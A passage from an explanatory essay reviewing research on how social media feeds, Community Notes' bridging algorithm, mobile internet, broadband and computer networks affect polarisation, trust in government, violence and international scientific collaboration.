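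This result is strong evidence against the idea that people need only hear the other side. It is weaker evidence about Allport's hypothesis, because the participants did not have to speak to anyone. They read statements by prominent opponents, many of whom were trying to win elections.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, published in 2021, in which the economist Ro'ee Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the opposing side. The gap between users' feelings about the two parties shrank by about one point on a 100-point scale. This doesn't contradict Bail's result, because Bail measured opinions on policy, and people can come to dislike the other side slightly less without changing those opinions.

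Conversation can reduce partisan hostility more than reading can. In an experiment published in 2022, Erik Santoro and David Broockman had Democrats and Republicans talk by video. Hostility fell sharply when they discussed an uncontroversial subject, such as their perfect day, but nearly all the improvement had disappeared three months later. Conversations about their disagreements did not reduce hostility. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports that affective polarisation falls after people interact in politically mixed groups and rises after they interact in like-minded ones.

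Stray and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood that pooled many attempts to reduce partisan hostility. The average improvement was 5.4 points on the 100-point scale, several times what Levy achieved. But most of the attempts were single sessions, and the analysis raised doubts about whether the effects would last and whether the methods could reach millions of people. Reaching millions matters less for technology risk than for national politics, because the people who negotiate limits on a weapon or run the leading laboratories are few enough to meet repeatedly in person and work on a common task.

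### Turning the algorithm off and on

Most users never arrange such meetings. They see the other side largely through the feed, the posts that a platform selects and orders for each person. Platforms usually rank posts by how likely the user is to click, comment or share. Critics suspect that this favours outrage, because angry posts attract attention.

In July 2023, academics working with Meta published three experiments on social media feeds around the 2020 US election. They are part of a series collected in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Each experiment lasted three months and involved more than 20,000 Facebook users. One replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, and did the same on Instagram. Another removed reshared posts. The last cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third.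 All three changed what people saw, but none produced a detectable change in polarisation.

Critics objected that the experiments took place in the last months of a presidential campaign, when most voters have made up their minds and hear about politics everywhere, and that three months is short compared with the years participants had already spent on the platforms. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues added in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to show less untrustworthy news. Users who kept the standard feed therefore saw less of this news than usual, which may have hidden some of the algorithm's effect.

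A later experiment suggests another reason for the null results, which is that switching off an algorithm may not undo its earlier effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About three quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed. As in the Meta study, moving these users to the chronological feed did not change their political views.

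Switching the algorithm on, however, made people who had previously used the chronological feed more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an overall index of views on policy and current events. The algorithmic feed showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists, and it favoured conservative posts over liberal ones. Users began to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would still see if they later turned the algorithm off. This may partly explain why switching it on and switching it off had different effects, but the people who had chosen a chronological feed may also differ from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

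Neither switch changed affective polarisation. The shift in opinions came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to be sure of differences between the parties. If the pattern is real, the algorithm pushed the two parties' opinions further apart without making their members dislike each other more.

### Moving hostile posts

Chronological ordering changes the position of every post, including harmless ones. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version published in *Science*, 2025) reports an experiment that targeted hostile posts specifically. The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X and gave them a browser extension that could reorder the feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including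 animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers did not change the feeds for the first three. After that, one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, because the extension moved them far down the feed. Another group saw 23% more than its control group. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Most participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they were probably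 not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The estimates are imprecise, and the true gain in warmth from seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 4 degrees. But the two groups moved in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts cause hostility. The experiment also helps explain why earlier studies, which changed how much people saw of each side, gave mixed results. Piccardi and colleagues instead changed how much hostility people saw.

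Stray and colleagues ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit, from before the 2024 presidential election until early 2025. Five groups each received a different ranking for up to six months. Two of the rankings favoured posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third inserted posts that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, a fourth inserted posts likely to interest both parties, and the fifth added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

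Taken together, the rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. Participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, which narrowed the gap in warmth by about 1.5 points out of 100. They trusted people in general slightly more. Their support for political violence, empathy for opponents and knowledge of the news did not detectably change, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The ranking that moved outrage down and the one that added news had the clearest effects. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, while time on X rose by about a third of a minute, so a platform could probably adopt such rankings without losing much business.

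Put side by side, the experiments that report effects on affective polarisation in standard deviations agree better than their headlines suggest:

| Treatment | Change in affective polarisation | Statistically significant by the study's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook, 2018 | −0.06 | No |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | −0.031 | No |
| Leaving Instagram, 2020 | −0.030 | No |
| Subscribing to opposing news outlets | −0.03 | Yes |
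| Five new rankings, 2024–25 | −0.027 | Yes |

Allcott and colleagues reported a fall of 0.031 as no significant effect, while Stray and colleagues reported a smaller fall as a success. The 2020 Facebook estimate would have narrowly passed the usual 5% significance test, but it failed the stricter test the researchers chose because they were examining many outcomes. The studies use different indexes, so their numbers are not exactly comparable. Still, each of these changes seems to reduce partisan dislike a little, by about as much as the long-term trend has added in one to three years.

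### How Community Notes rewards agreement

In the reranking experiments, researchers defined what counts as constructive and software applied their definition. Another method lets users judge but gives special weight to approval from people who normally disagree. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls this bridging-based ranking and cites X's Community Notes as a prominent example. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows the public only the notes that score well enough.

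Until the end of February 2022, a note appeared if about 84% of its raters called it helpful. Volunteers tended to approve notes from their own side and reject those from the other, so the larger camp could get one-sided notes published. The system that replaced this rule treats each rating as a sum of four parts:

rating ≈ overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

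A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The software estimates all the parts at once by finding the values that best fit the ratings. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that it needs only the ratings, so volunteers don't state a party. Those who repeatedly rate the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoint numbers, and those who repeatedly disagree end up with opposite ones.

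Suppose 100 equally lenient volunteers rate two notes, and the overall average rating is 0.3. Ninety of them have a viewpoint of −1 and ten have a viewpoint of +1. All of the ninety and none of the ten find the first note helpful. Eighty-one of the ninety and nine of the ten find the second note helpful. Each note has 90% approval, so the old rule would publish both.

The new system separates them. Both camps give the second note an average of 0.9, so its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The camps give the first note averages of 1 and 0, so its helpfulness is 0.2 and its viewpoint is −0.5, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), a note must have a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint strictly between −0.5 and 0.5, so only the second note appears. In this example, the score depends on the average of the two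 camps' average ratings, so the larger camp has no more influence than the smaller one. The real system also keeps the scores of notes with few ratings low, to guard against flukes and organised voting.

Community Notes is probably the closest thing now in wide use to Drexler's hypertext. It also avoids a risk in his scheme, that rival camps would see different objections, because it shows everyone the same note and publishes it only if both camps find it helpful.

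The rule change seems to have affected the volunteers themselves. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after the change. Contributors' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two clusters, and a measure of how cleanly the volunteers split into opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%, but their disagreements followed party lines less closely.

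This may be an improvement for cooperation, because people who oppose each other on one question can still be allies on the next. The evidence is weaker than in the experiments above, because X changed the rule for everyone at once while the pool of volunteers was growing. However, the pattern held among volunteers active in both periods. Ten outside judges also rated the later notes more helpful on average, but they assessed only 160 notes, and the difference could be due to chance.

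Requiring agreement delays notes and reduces the number of posts that display one. Bertani and colleagues cite research showing that posts with a visible note get fewer reposts, but that only about 13% of posts for which someone has written a note ever display one. Notes take 26 hours to appear on average, while half of a post's reposts come within about six hours. If the remaining reposts kept halving at that rate, about 95% would have happened before the note appeared. Many notes go unpublished because too few people rate them. *Needs More Ratings* counts 178,783 such notes whose ratings are otherwise favourable enough for publication. The most divisive posts also appear less likely to receive a note that both sides accept, so the method may work least well on the posts people disagree about most.

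### Whole societies and rival countries

All the randomised experiments changed the experience of scattered individuals while the people around them carried on as before. Felton (2026) points out in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that critics are worried about the effects of almost everyone adopting social media, which these experiments do not measure. A household that gave up its telephone in 1960 would still have lived in a city that telephones had reshaped. Similarly, someone who leaves Facebook for five weeks still reads newspapers that choose stories with Facebook in mind, votes for politicians who campaign on it and talks to friends who use it.

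The effect on a whole society could be much larger than 0.03 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. They also expect that a platform that adopted their rankings for all its users would reduce polarisation further, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently and less polarised users share less polarising posts. This is reasonable, but nobody has tested it, and some effects could shrink at scale. For example, a person who quits social media alone may miss friends who are still online, which would not happen if they all quit together.

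The effects of long exposure are also hard to study with these experiments. Leaving Facebook for a few weeks cannot give adults the opinions they would have held if they hadn't used it for ten years, and Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that some changes remain after the algorithm that caused them is turned off. The volunteers are also unusual. Meta showed invitations to 10.6 million Facebook users for the 2020 deactivation study, and fewer than 53,000 agreed to take part and were willing to leave for the money offered. Natural experiments on the internet's arrival can capture slower and broader effects.

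None of these experiments tested contact between the citizens of rival states. The studies in Bosnia and Cyprus came closest, since the ethnic groups there have fought each other, but the participants in each study lived in one small country. *Getting connected* surveyed 87 Iranians and 73 Israelis about their contact on Facebook. However, it reached them through two pages called Iran-Loves-Israel and Israel-Loves-Iran, and the respondents had chosen how much contact to have. The survey therefore cannot separate the effect of contact from the goodwill that brought people to those pages.

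Gauthier and colleagues measured one opinion about international conflict, users' views on the war in Ukraine. After seven weeks, users who had switched from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic feed were 0.12 standard deviations more sympathetic to Russia's position and 7 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their opinions changed without any contact with Russians or Ukrainians beyond what the feed included. Even that much contact is rare on these platforms between people in the United States and China, the leading countries in AI, because China blocks Facebook, Instagram and X.

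## What happened where the internet and mobile phones arrived

In 2007, 4% of the world's population lived in areas with 3G, the first kind of mobile network that let people browse the web freely and watch videos on their phones. By 2018 the figure was 69%, according to the World Economic Forum's *This is how the internet influences government policy* (2019). The networks reached some regions years before others, and researchers have used these differences as natural experiments. The studies measure what happens when a whole town or region goes online, which experiments on individual users can't do. They mostly test the first step of the claim, from contact to shared beliefs, and the last step, joint action, which here includes organised violence.

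### Comparing early and late places

Regions with good networks are usually richer and more urban than regions without them, so simply comparing the two would be misleading. Researchers instead compare how each changes over time. Suppose trust in the government falls from 50% to 46% in a region that gets 3G, and from 56% to 55% in a region that doesn't. Trust in the first region would probably have fallen by one point without 3G, as it did in the second, so the estimated effect of 3G is a fall of three points. This method, called difference-in-differences, works even if the regions start with different levels of trust, as long as trust would have changed by the same amount in both without 3G.

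This condition can fail. Phone companies tend to build first where incomes are growing, and growing incomes may also change people's politics. Researchers therefore adjust for income and check whether attitudes were already diverging before the network arrived. Some also use a chance factor that delayed construction, often lightning. Its power surges damage phone masts and make networks more expensive to run, so stormy regions tended to get 3G later. Comparing stormy regions with calm ones gives a second estimate, which is reliable if lightning affects political trends only by delaying the network.

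Even a perfect comparison of regions with and without coverage misses some effects. People without coverage still talk to relatives who have it, which makes the regions more alike and the estimate too small. The comparison also misses anything that changes the whole country at once. If the internet made every national politician more aggressive, voters in all regions would hear the same speeches, and the estimate would include none of their effect.

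### Trust in government

*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019), the study that covers the most countries, combined maps of 3G coverage with opinion surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. In the average region, coverage spread to another 39% of the population during that time. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%, and raised the share of people who thought the government was corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77%. The effect on confidence was larger in rural areas, at 3.5 points.

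The lightning comparison gave somewhat larger effects in the same direction. Guriev and colleagues also ran two checks, and both results fit the idea that 3G worked by spreading political information. The older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but hardly any internet, did not lower approval of the government. 3G also did not change confidence in the local police, whose work people can see for themselves.

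The effect appeared only in countries that did not censor the internet, and it was stronger where the government controlled newspapers and television. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval of the government. Corruption scandals increased people's perception of corruption more in regions with 3G than in regions without it. Easier communication seems to have made people's beliefs about corruption more accurate, which is good evidence for the first step of the claim. It is also roughly what Drexler hoped for, since people with independent information could correct what their government told them. Guriev and colleagues could not test how much false stories also contributed, but they describe how supporters of Jair Bolsonaro spread many of them over WhatsApp during Brazil's 2018 election.

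European election results are harder to explain by better information alone. In the average European district, 3G coverage grew from 37% to 90% of the population, which reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6. Other opposition parties, including the Greens, gained nothing, although voters who had only learned that their government was corrupt could have turned to them too.

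Manacorda, Tabellini and Tesei studied the same period in 84,564 municipalities across 22 European countries. They found that mobile internet increased support for right-wing populists, mainly in poorer areas. Survey data showed that it also increased nationalism and dislike of strangers and minorities, while Negroponte had predicted the opposite effect on prejudice. Choi and Laughlin (2023) conclude that mobile internet can also hinder state-building in diverse societies in Africa, and that its effect is stronger close to presidential elections.

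These changes could make cooperation between countries harder. A government that its voters distrust may struggle to persuade them to accept a costly treaty, and nationalist voters may not want one. But voters who are better at detecting their government's lies might also notice if it broke a treaty. None of these findings is about support for international agreements, so it is unclear which effect matters more.

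### Broadband and American partisans

In the United States, local rules about digging up streets and parks strongly influenced where companies laid broadband cables. After a 1996 law gave municipalities control over this land, some states limited the fees and obstacles that municipalities could impose, while others left them more freedom. *The Hostile Audience* (Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar, 2015) used an index of 52 such rules as a natural experiment. It found no sign that conservative, rich or well-educated states had chosen looser rules, or that states with looser rules had been more polarised in 2000.

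Their measure of affective polarisation came from large surveys during the 2004 and 2008 presidential campaigns, in which people rated both candidates. It runs from 0, complete preference for the other party's candidate, to 1, complete preference for one's own. If every state had adopted the loosest rules, the measure would have risen from 0.65 to about 0.67. This means the average gap between the two candidates' ratings, out of 100, would have grown from about 30 points to 34.

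Lelkes and colleagues think broadband does this by increasing the amount of news people read, even if their tastes stay the same. Suppose someone reads ten articles a week that favour their party and five that favour the other. If a faster connection doubles their reading to twenty and ten, the surplus grows from five to ten. Browsing records fit this account, since households with broadband visited partisan news sites about twice as often as those with dial-up. But these records don't come from the natural experiment, and people who choose to pay for broadband may be more interested in news anyway.

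The estimate is uncertain because the rules varied only between states, so the effective sample was 48 states despite more than 100,000 survey answers. The check on polarisation in 2000 could easily have missed a small difference between so few states. But Lelkes and colleagues repeated the analysis using terrain instead of the rules, because cables are cheaper to lay on flat land. They again found that broadband increased hostility, though the effect was only about half to two thirds as large as the first estimate.

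Mobile internet had a similar effect on opinions. In *Mobile Internet and Political Polarization*, Melnikov (2023) used surveys of almost 1.8 million Americans to compare postal areas that got 3G at different times. After 3G arrived, Democrats became more liberal and Republicans more conservative, including in their views on abortion, immigration and health insurance. The older 2G network had no such effect. Republicans began to visit more websites that spread misinformation, while Democrats read slightly more traditional news, and this difference in what they read moved their beliefs apart.

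Melnikov also found signs of a backlash. In Republican areas whose neighbours already read a lot of misinformation, people became more liberal after 3G arrived. If they were reacting to what their neighbours had come to believe, the internet can change the opinions of people who never see the misinformation themselves.

### The problem of older Americans

Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?*, found that polarisation in the United States grew most among the people least likely to use the internet, which suggests that the internet was not the main cause. They combined nine measures, including hostility towards the other party and voting for one party in every contest, into a single index. Between 1996 and 2012, the index rose by 0.38 among people aged 75 and over and by 0.05 among those under 40. In 2012, about 80% of the younger group used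 social media, compared with less than 20% of the older group.

The gap persisted when Boxell and colleagues added data from the 2016 election. According to Brown University's *Web use does not account for the rapid growth in political polarization* (2017), hostility between the parties grew three times as fast among people over 65 as among those under 40.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the theory, that people polarise because of what they personally see on social media, but weaker evidence about the internet in general. Older people were much less likely to have internet access throughout the period, but their access grew by about as much as young people's until 2008, and by more after that. So if people polarised when they first went online, we would not expect much less polarisation among the old. Boxell and colleagues also accept that the internet may affect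 older people indirectly, for example by changing which politicians win elections or what television channels broadcast. Cable news, which older Americans watch a great deal, could report a quarrel that started on Twitter to people who have never used the site.

### Twelve wealthy democracies

Wealthy democracies all got the internet at about the same time, so comparing them is another way to test the theory. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, compares twelve countries using 149 surveys, some from as early as the 1960s. It measures how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards others, on a scale of 0 to 100. In the United States the gap grew from 27 points in 1978 to 56 in 2020. It also grew in five other countries but shrank in the remaining six.

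In an early nine-country version, Boxell and colleagues concluded that the internet does not explain this pattern well, because a cause that affected every country should not have had opposite effects. They suggested looking at factors more specific to the United States, such as partisan cable news and racial divisions. The published version is more cautious, and its separate estimates for the years before and after 2000 show why.

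| Country | Change per decade before 2000 (points) | Change per decade after 2000 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +2.8 | +9.3 |
| Japan | −2.3 | +6.6 |
| France | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Canada | −0.1 | +4.7 |
| Denmark | +1.7 | +3.4 |
| New Zealand | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Sweden | −5.3 | +3.4 |
| Australia | −4.7 | +0.5 |
| Switzerland | +6.8 | +0.4 |
| Norway | −3.0 | +0.4 |
| Britain | −2.0 | −0.1 |
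| Germany | −4.6 | −2.4 |

Affective polarisation was rising in four of the twelve countries before 2000 and in ten of them afterwards. We would expect this if the internet increased polarisation everywhere, on top of national trends that differed for other reasons. But many other things changed after 2000, including immigration and the financial crisis of 2008. Several estimates also rest on only three or four surveys, and of the ten increases after 2000, only the American one is too large to explain by chance.

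Boxell and colleagues found no clear relationship between how fast online news spread in a country and how fast its parties grew apart. The strongest relationship was with polarisation among politicians. But the study covered only twelve countries, which all adopted the internet at similar speeds, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect.

The American studies therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. By Lelkes and colleagues' estimates, the spread of broadband between 2000 and 2008 widened the gap between the ratings of the two candidates by 2 to 5 points. At the American rate in the table, the gap in feelings about the parties would have grown by about 7 points over the same eight years. The two measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the internet having a real effect alongside other causes that may matter more, as the age pattern suggests.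 The gap in feelings about the parties shrank in Germany, which shows that a wealthy democracy can go online without partisan hostility growing.

### A review of 496 studies

Studies of one country can mislead. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covers 496 articles on how internet and social media use relates to politics. For the ten most studied outcomes, it classifies each of 354 results as good or bad for democracy. Digital media use was mostly associated with more political participation and, less consistently, with more political knowledge. It was also associated with less trust in institutions and more polarisation, populism and hatred.

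Most of the benefits appeared in emerging democracies and autocracies, especially in South America, Africa and South Asia, while the harms appeared mainly in Europe and the United States. One possible reason is that people in a country with a controlled press have more to learn from the internet, as Guriev and colleagues found. However, few researchers have looked for harms such as polarisation in authoritarian countries. Whether an effect counts as a benefit or a harm is also partly a matter of judgement, because a fall in trust may be harmful in Sweden but reasonable under a dictator.

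Only 24 of the articles could support conclusions about cause and effect, not counting some about websites that help people choose a party. In the other articles, people who already distrusted the government may simply have spent more time online. The 24 articles mostly agreed with the rest, but one of them, Levy's Facebook experiment, found that affective polarisation fell slightly.

Counting results also gives small and large effects the same weight, and it can make the evidence look more consistent than it is if researchers leave null results unpublished. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found few null results, and when they asked researchers for unpublished work, they received none that qualified. For outcomes such as participation and knowledge, 76% of results (103 of 136) were favourable to digital media when researchers had not shared their data, compared with 58% (19 of 33) when they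 had. The favourable findings on participation may therefore be somewhat overstated.

In 2025, Ziqian Xia, Jinquan Ye and Ramit Debnath published a replication of the review. They found a few minor coding errors, none of which affected its main results, then screened 2,567 newer papers and added the 110 that met the original criteria. The new papers, which ran to March 2024, showed the same overall pattern. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the lead author's employer, announced this in a press release titled *The evidence is piling up*. The replication did add evidence, but it used the same method on the same kind of literature, so it has the same weaknesses. Lisa Oswald, who co-wrote the review, made a similar point, telling the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft that the urgent question is still "What causes what?"

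More participation means more joint action, so the review supports the last step of the claim within countries. But most of the participants already agreed with one another. Arab Spring protesters, for example, shared a goal that phones and social media helped them pursue. Similarly, Manacorda and Tesei showed in *Liberation Technology* that basic mobile phone coverage in Africa between 1998 and 2012 led to more protests during economic downturns, when people had a reason to protest.

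### Phones and organised violence

Mobile phones can also help people who want to fight. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, divided Africa into small squares and compared phone coverage with the location of organised violence. Squares with coverage were significantly more likely to have violent conflict, even after accounting for other common explanations and for fixed differences between places. Such violence was rare, however. Only 3.3% of the squares had any in 2008, according to Popular Science's *Can The Expansion Of Cell Phone Coverage Lead To Violent Conflict?*, so even a large relative increase would leave most covered areas peaceful.

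Pierskalla and Hollenbach argue that phones help rebels cooperate. A rebellion is a social dilemma for its members, because everyone who supports the cause benefits if it wins, but only those who fight risk being killed. A commander with a phone can check whether distant fighters are doing their part and bring several groups to the same place at the same time. In the laboratory experiments on rival groups, groups also competed harder when their members could talk to each other.

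Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found the opposite in Iraq, where insurgent attacks fell in districts that got more phone towers, and also in the areas that new towers covered. Their paper, *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (2015), covers 2004 to 2009, when companies were building a mobile network in a country that had hardly had one under Saddam Hussein.

Their explanation is that phones made it safer for civilians to inform on insurgents. An Iraqi who knew where insurgents had buried a bomb could call a tip line from home instead of approaching a soldier or visiting a base, which neighbours might see and report to the insurgents. Soldiers could also listen to insurgents' calls and trace their phones. The Taliban seem to have recognised this danger. In 2008 they threatened to attack Afghan phone companies' towers unless the companies switched off their signals at night, because foreign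 troops were using the phones to track fighters.

Phones probably both reduce and increase violence, depending on who can make better use of them. The American forces in Iraq had the staff and equipment to act on a tip within hours, whereas many African governments had little presence where rebels operated and so were less able to respond. If this is right, phones should reduce violence where a capable army has some support among civilians, and increase it where the state is weak or where civilians fear the army more than the rebels.

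Differences in the data may also explain part of the disagreement. The African study relied on records of violence compiled largely from news reports, and journalists hear about an attack more easily when witnesses can phone them. Shapiro and Weidmann used the American military's records, which depend less on civilian phones. Weidmann later compared both kinds of record in Afghanistan and found that news reports were more likely to include an attack if it happened in an area with phone coverage. More reporting may therefore explain some of the extra violence recorded in Africa, although nobody knows how much.

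The Iraqi result is also relevant to verification. Inspectors looking for a secret weapons programme depend partly on insiders willing to talk, and a scientist who can report anonymously is in much the same position as the Iraqi with a phone. But governments can trace phones, so the technology protects informants only if the authorities they are informing on can't monitor it.

### Facebook, radio and attacks on minorities

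Communication can also spread hatred to people who don't belong to any organisation. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany, where about a million people had sought asylum in 2015 and 2016. They measured hostility by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany, a far-right party. In weeks with many such posts, attacks increased more in towns with a larger share of Facebook users than in otherwise similar towns.

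This alone would not show that Facebook caused the attacks, since hateful people may both use it more and react more strongly to the news. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at weeks when Facebook or the local internet had broken down, and found that the link between online hostility and attacks largely disappeared. This test is convincing because technical faults have nothing to do with how people in a town feel about refugees. The result shows that Facebook helped turn hostility into violence, but not that it created the hostility.

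Evidence from Russia supports this distinction. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues describe a study in which social media increased ethnic hate crimes only in places where nationalist feeling was already strong. The effect was largest for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that social media helped them find one another and organise.

Radio has done far more damage than this. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the station RTLM urged the Hutu majority to kill the Tutsi minority. *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), by the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott, compares villages that could receive the station with similar villages nearby where hills blocked the signal. More people took part in the killing where reception was good. The paper attributes about 10% of participation, or around 51,000 perpetrators, to the station. Part of the effect was indirect, because militias that formed in villages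 with good reception spread the violence to neighbouring villages without it.

RTLM broadcast a single message in one direction, which fits McLuhan's view of radio better than the conversation between equals that optimists such as Carty had in mind. But the content mattered as much as the medium. After the genocide, a radio soap opera called *Musekeweya* promoted reconciliation, and Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues cite a year-long field experiment in which it reduced prejudice. More precisely, it changed listeners' ideas about how people ought to behave, and some of their own behaviour, more than their private beliefs. That may be enough for cooperation, since people can live peacefully with neighbours they don't like.

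### Wars between states

None of these studies measures war between states, which matters most for technology risks, and their method is poorly suited to it. A phone network can reach one region before another, but a country goes to war as a whole, so there is no unconnected region to compare. Researchers would have to compare countries instead, which is hard because wars between states are rare and the countries that got the internet first were mostly rich democracies already at peace with one another.

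The available evidence is indirect. The political scientist Douglas Van Belle reported in 1997 that two countries with a free press very rarely fight each other. This is encouraging, but countries with a free press usually also have elections, wealth and alliances, any of which might explain the peace. Press freedom also depends on what a government allows people to publish, and cheaper communication does not guarantee that governments will allow more.

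Russians and Ukrainians had more everyday contact with each other than the citizens of almost any other pair of rival countries, yet Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Most Ukrainians understood Russian, many had relatives across the border, and the Russian social network VKontakte was among the most popular websites in Ukraine until the government blocked it in 2017. The case shows that extensive contact is not enough to prevent war, but one case can't show whether contact made war more or less likely.

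Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues note that after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Putin banned most of the social media platforms that bypassed state-controlled media, probably to keep Russians from learning about the attack. Guriev and colleagues found that mobile internet did not reduce confidence in governments that censored it, which suggests that such a ban can work. A leader planning a war can therefore cut off the contact that might have turned the public against it.

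## Whether the internet has produced coordinated research

Governments should find science harder to cut off than social media, because their own researchers need to read foreign work. In a 1995 *Wired* column in Elon University's database, Nicholas Negroponte went further and wrote that the Net makes scientific isolationism impossible, "even if governments want such a policy". Researchers had often waited more than a year for a journal to print their papers, but the Net let them share ideas almost at once. Elon University also quotes Negroponte as saying that people in developing countries could now contribute, because a $2,000 computer had more power than his university's central computer when he was a student.

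He predicts that researchers will exchange more across borders and that governments can't stop them. "Exchange" covers activities that differ greatly in difficulty. One person can share results by posting a paper, but dividing up work requires partners who agree on who does what. Agreeing to hold dangerous work back is harder still, because anyone who breaks the agreement can undo it for everybody. Citations and co-authored papers record sharing and division of work fairly well, but they test joint action, the last step of the claim, mostly among people who already have a common goal.

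### Bitnet and American universities

The best evidence that a computer network increases joint research comes from Bitnet, which gave universities email and file transfer in the 1980s, before the Web. *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) studied 270 American universities and the papers their staff published in seven electrical engineering journals from 1981 to 1991. Three institutions were connected in 1981 and 225 were by 1990. For each of the 36,315 pairs of universities, the study compared joint papers before and after both had joined, using pairs in which at least one hadn't yet joined as the comparison group.

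Collaboration between pairs of universities rose by about 40% once both had joined the network, after adjustment for changes in research spending and staff. The increase began the year after both joined and did not occur when only one did, as we would expect if the network caused it. The absolute effect was small. Most pairs never wrote a paper together, and joining produced roughly one more collaborating pair a year for every 1,500 connected pairs.

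The gains went mainly to universities in the middle third by research funding. Their collaboration with universities in the top third more than doubled, while collaboration between top universities did not clearly change. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network let universities specialise. For example, a well-equipped laboratory could run an experiment and send the data elsewhere for analysis. This supports Negroponte's hope for smaller players, although the lowest third did not clearly benefit.

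The effect on these mixed pairs was several times larger when the two universities were close together, as with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University in the Boston area. Neighbours meet more often and so have more ideas to follow up by email, even though email saves more trouble for distant colleagues. Bitnet seems to have supplemented meetings more than it replaced them.

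Universities may have joined Bitnet because their staff already wanted to collaborate. Agrawal and Goldfarb accept this possibility and say only that Bitnet made collaboration easier. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that patenting by inventors connected to universities also rose after Bitnet arrived, mainly through teams that had not worked together before. Bitnet therefore probably helped people find new partners as well as stay in touch with old ones. But both studies cover universities in one country, where collaboration didn't have to cross a border and no government was trying to prevent it.

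### The share of papers that cross borders

International collaboration has grown too. Axios' *The global web of science collaboration is expanding* (2023) cites official US figures showing that international teams wrote 16% of the world's science and engineering papers in 2003 and nearly 23% in 2022. *Discovery* (2026), from the US government's centre for science statistics (NCSES), gives the latest figure, 22% for 2024. The share therefore stopped growing after the pandemic had made video meetings routine. The number of international papers probably still rose slightly, because total output grew by 9% between 2022 and 2024.

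China is the main reason that the number of internationally co-authored papers has grown faster than their share of all papers. According to Clarivate, a company that indexes research, China published 26,200 papers in 2000, about 6,000 of them with foreign co-authors. In 2024 it published 878,000, more than 163,000 of them with foreign co-authors. The number of international papers grew 27-fold, but their share of Chinese output fell from 23% to 19%. China now produces almost a third of the world's papers, so its low rate of foreign collaboration holds down the world average. In Britain the rate rose from 37% in 2003 to 69% in 2024.

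### Distance, travel and money

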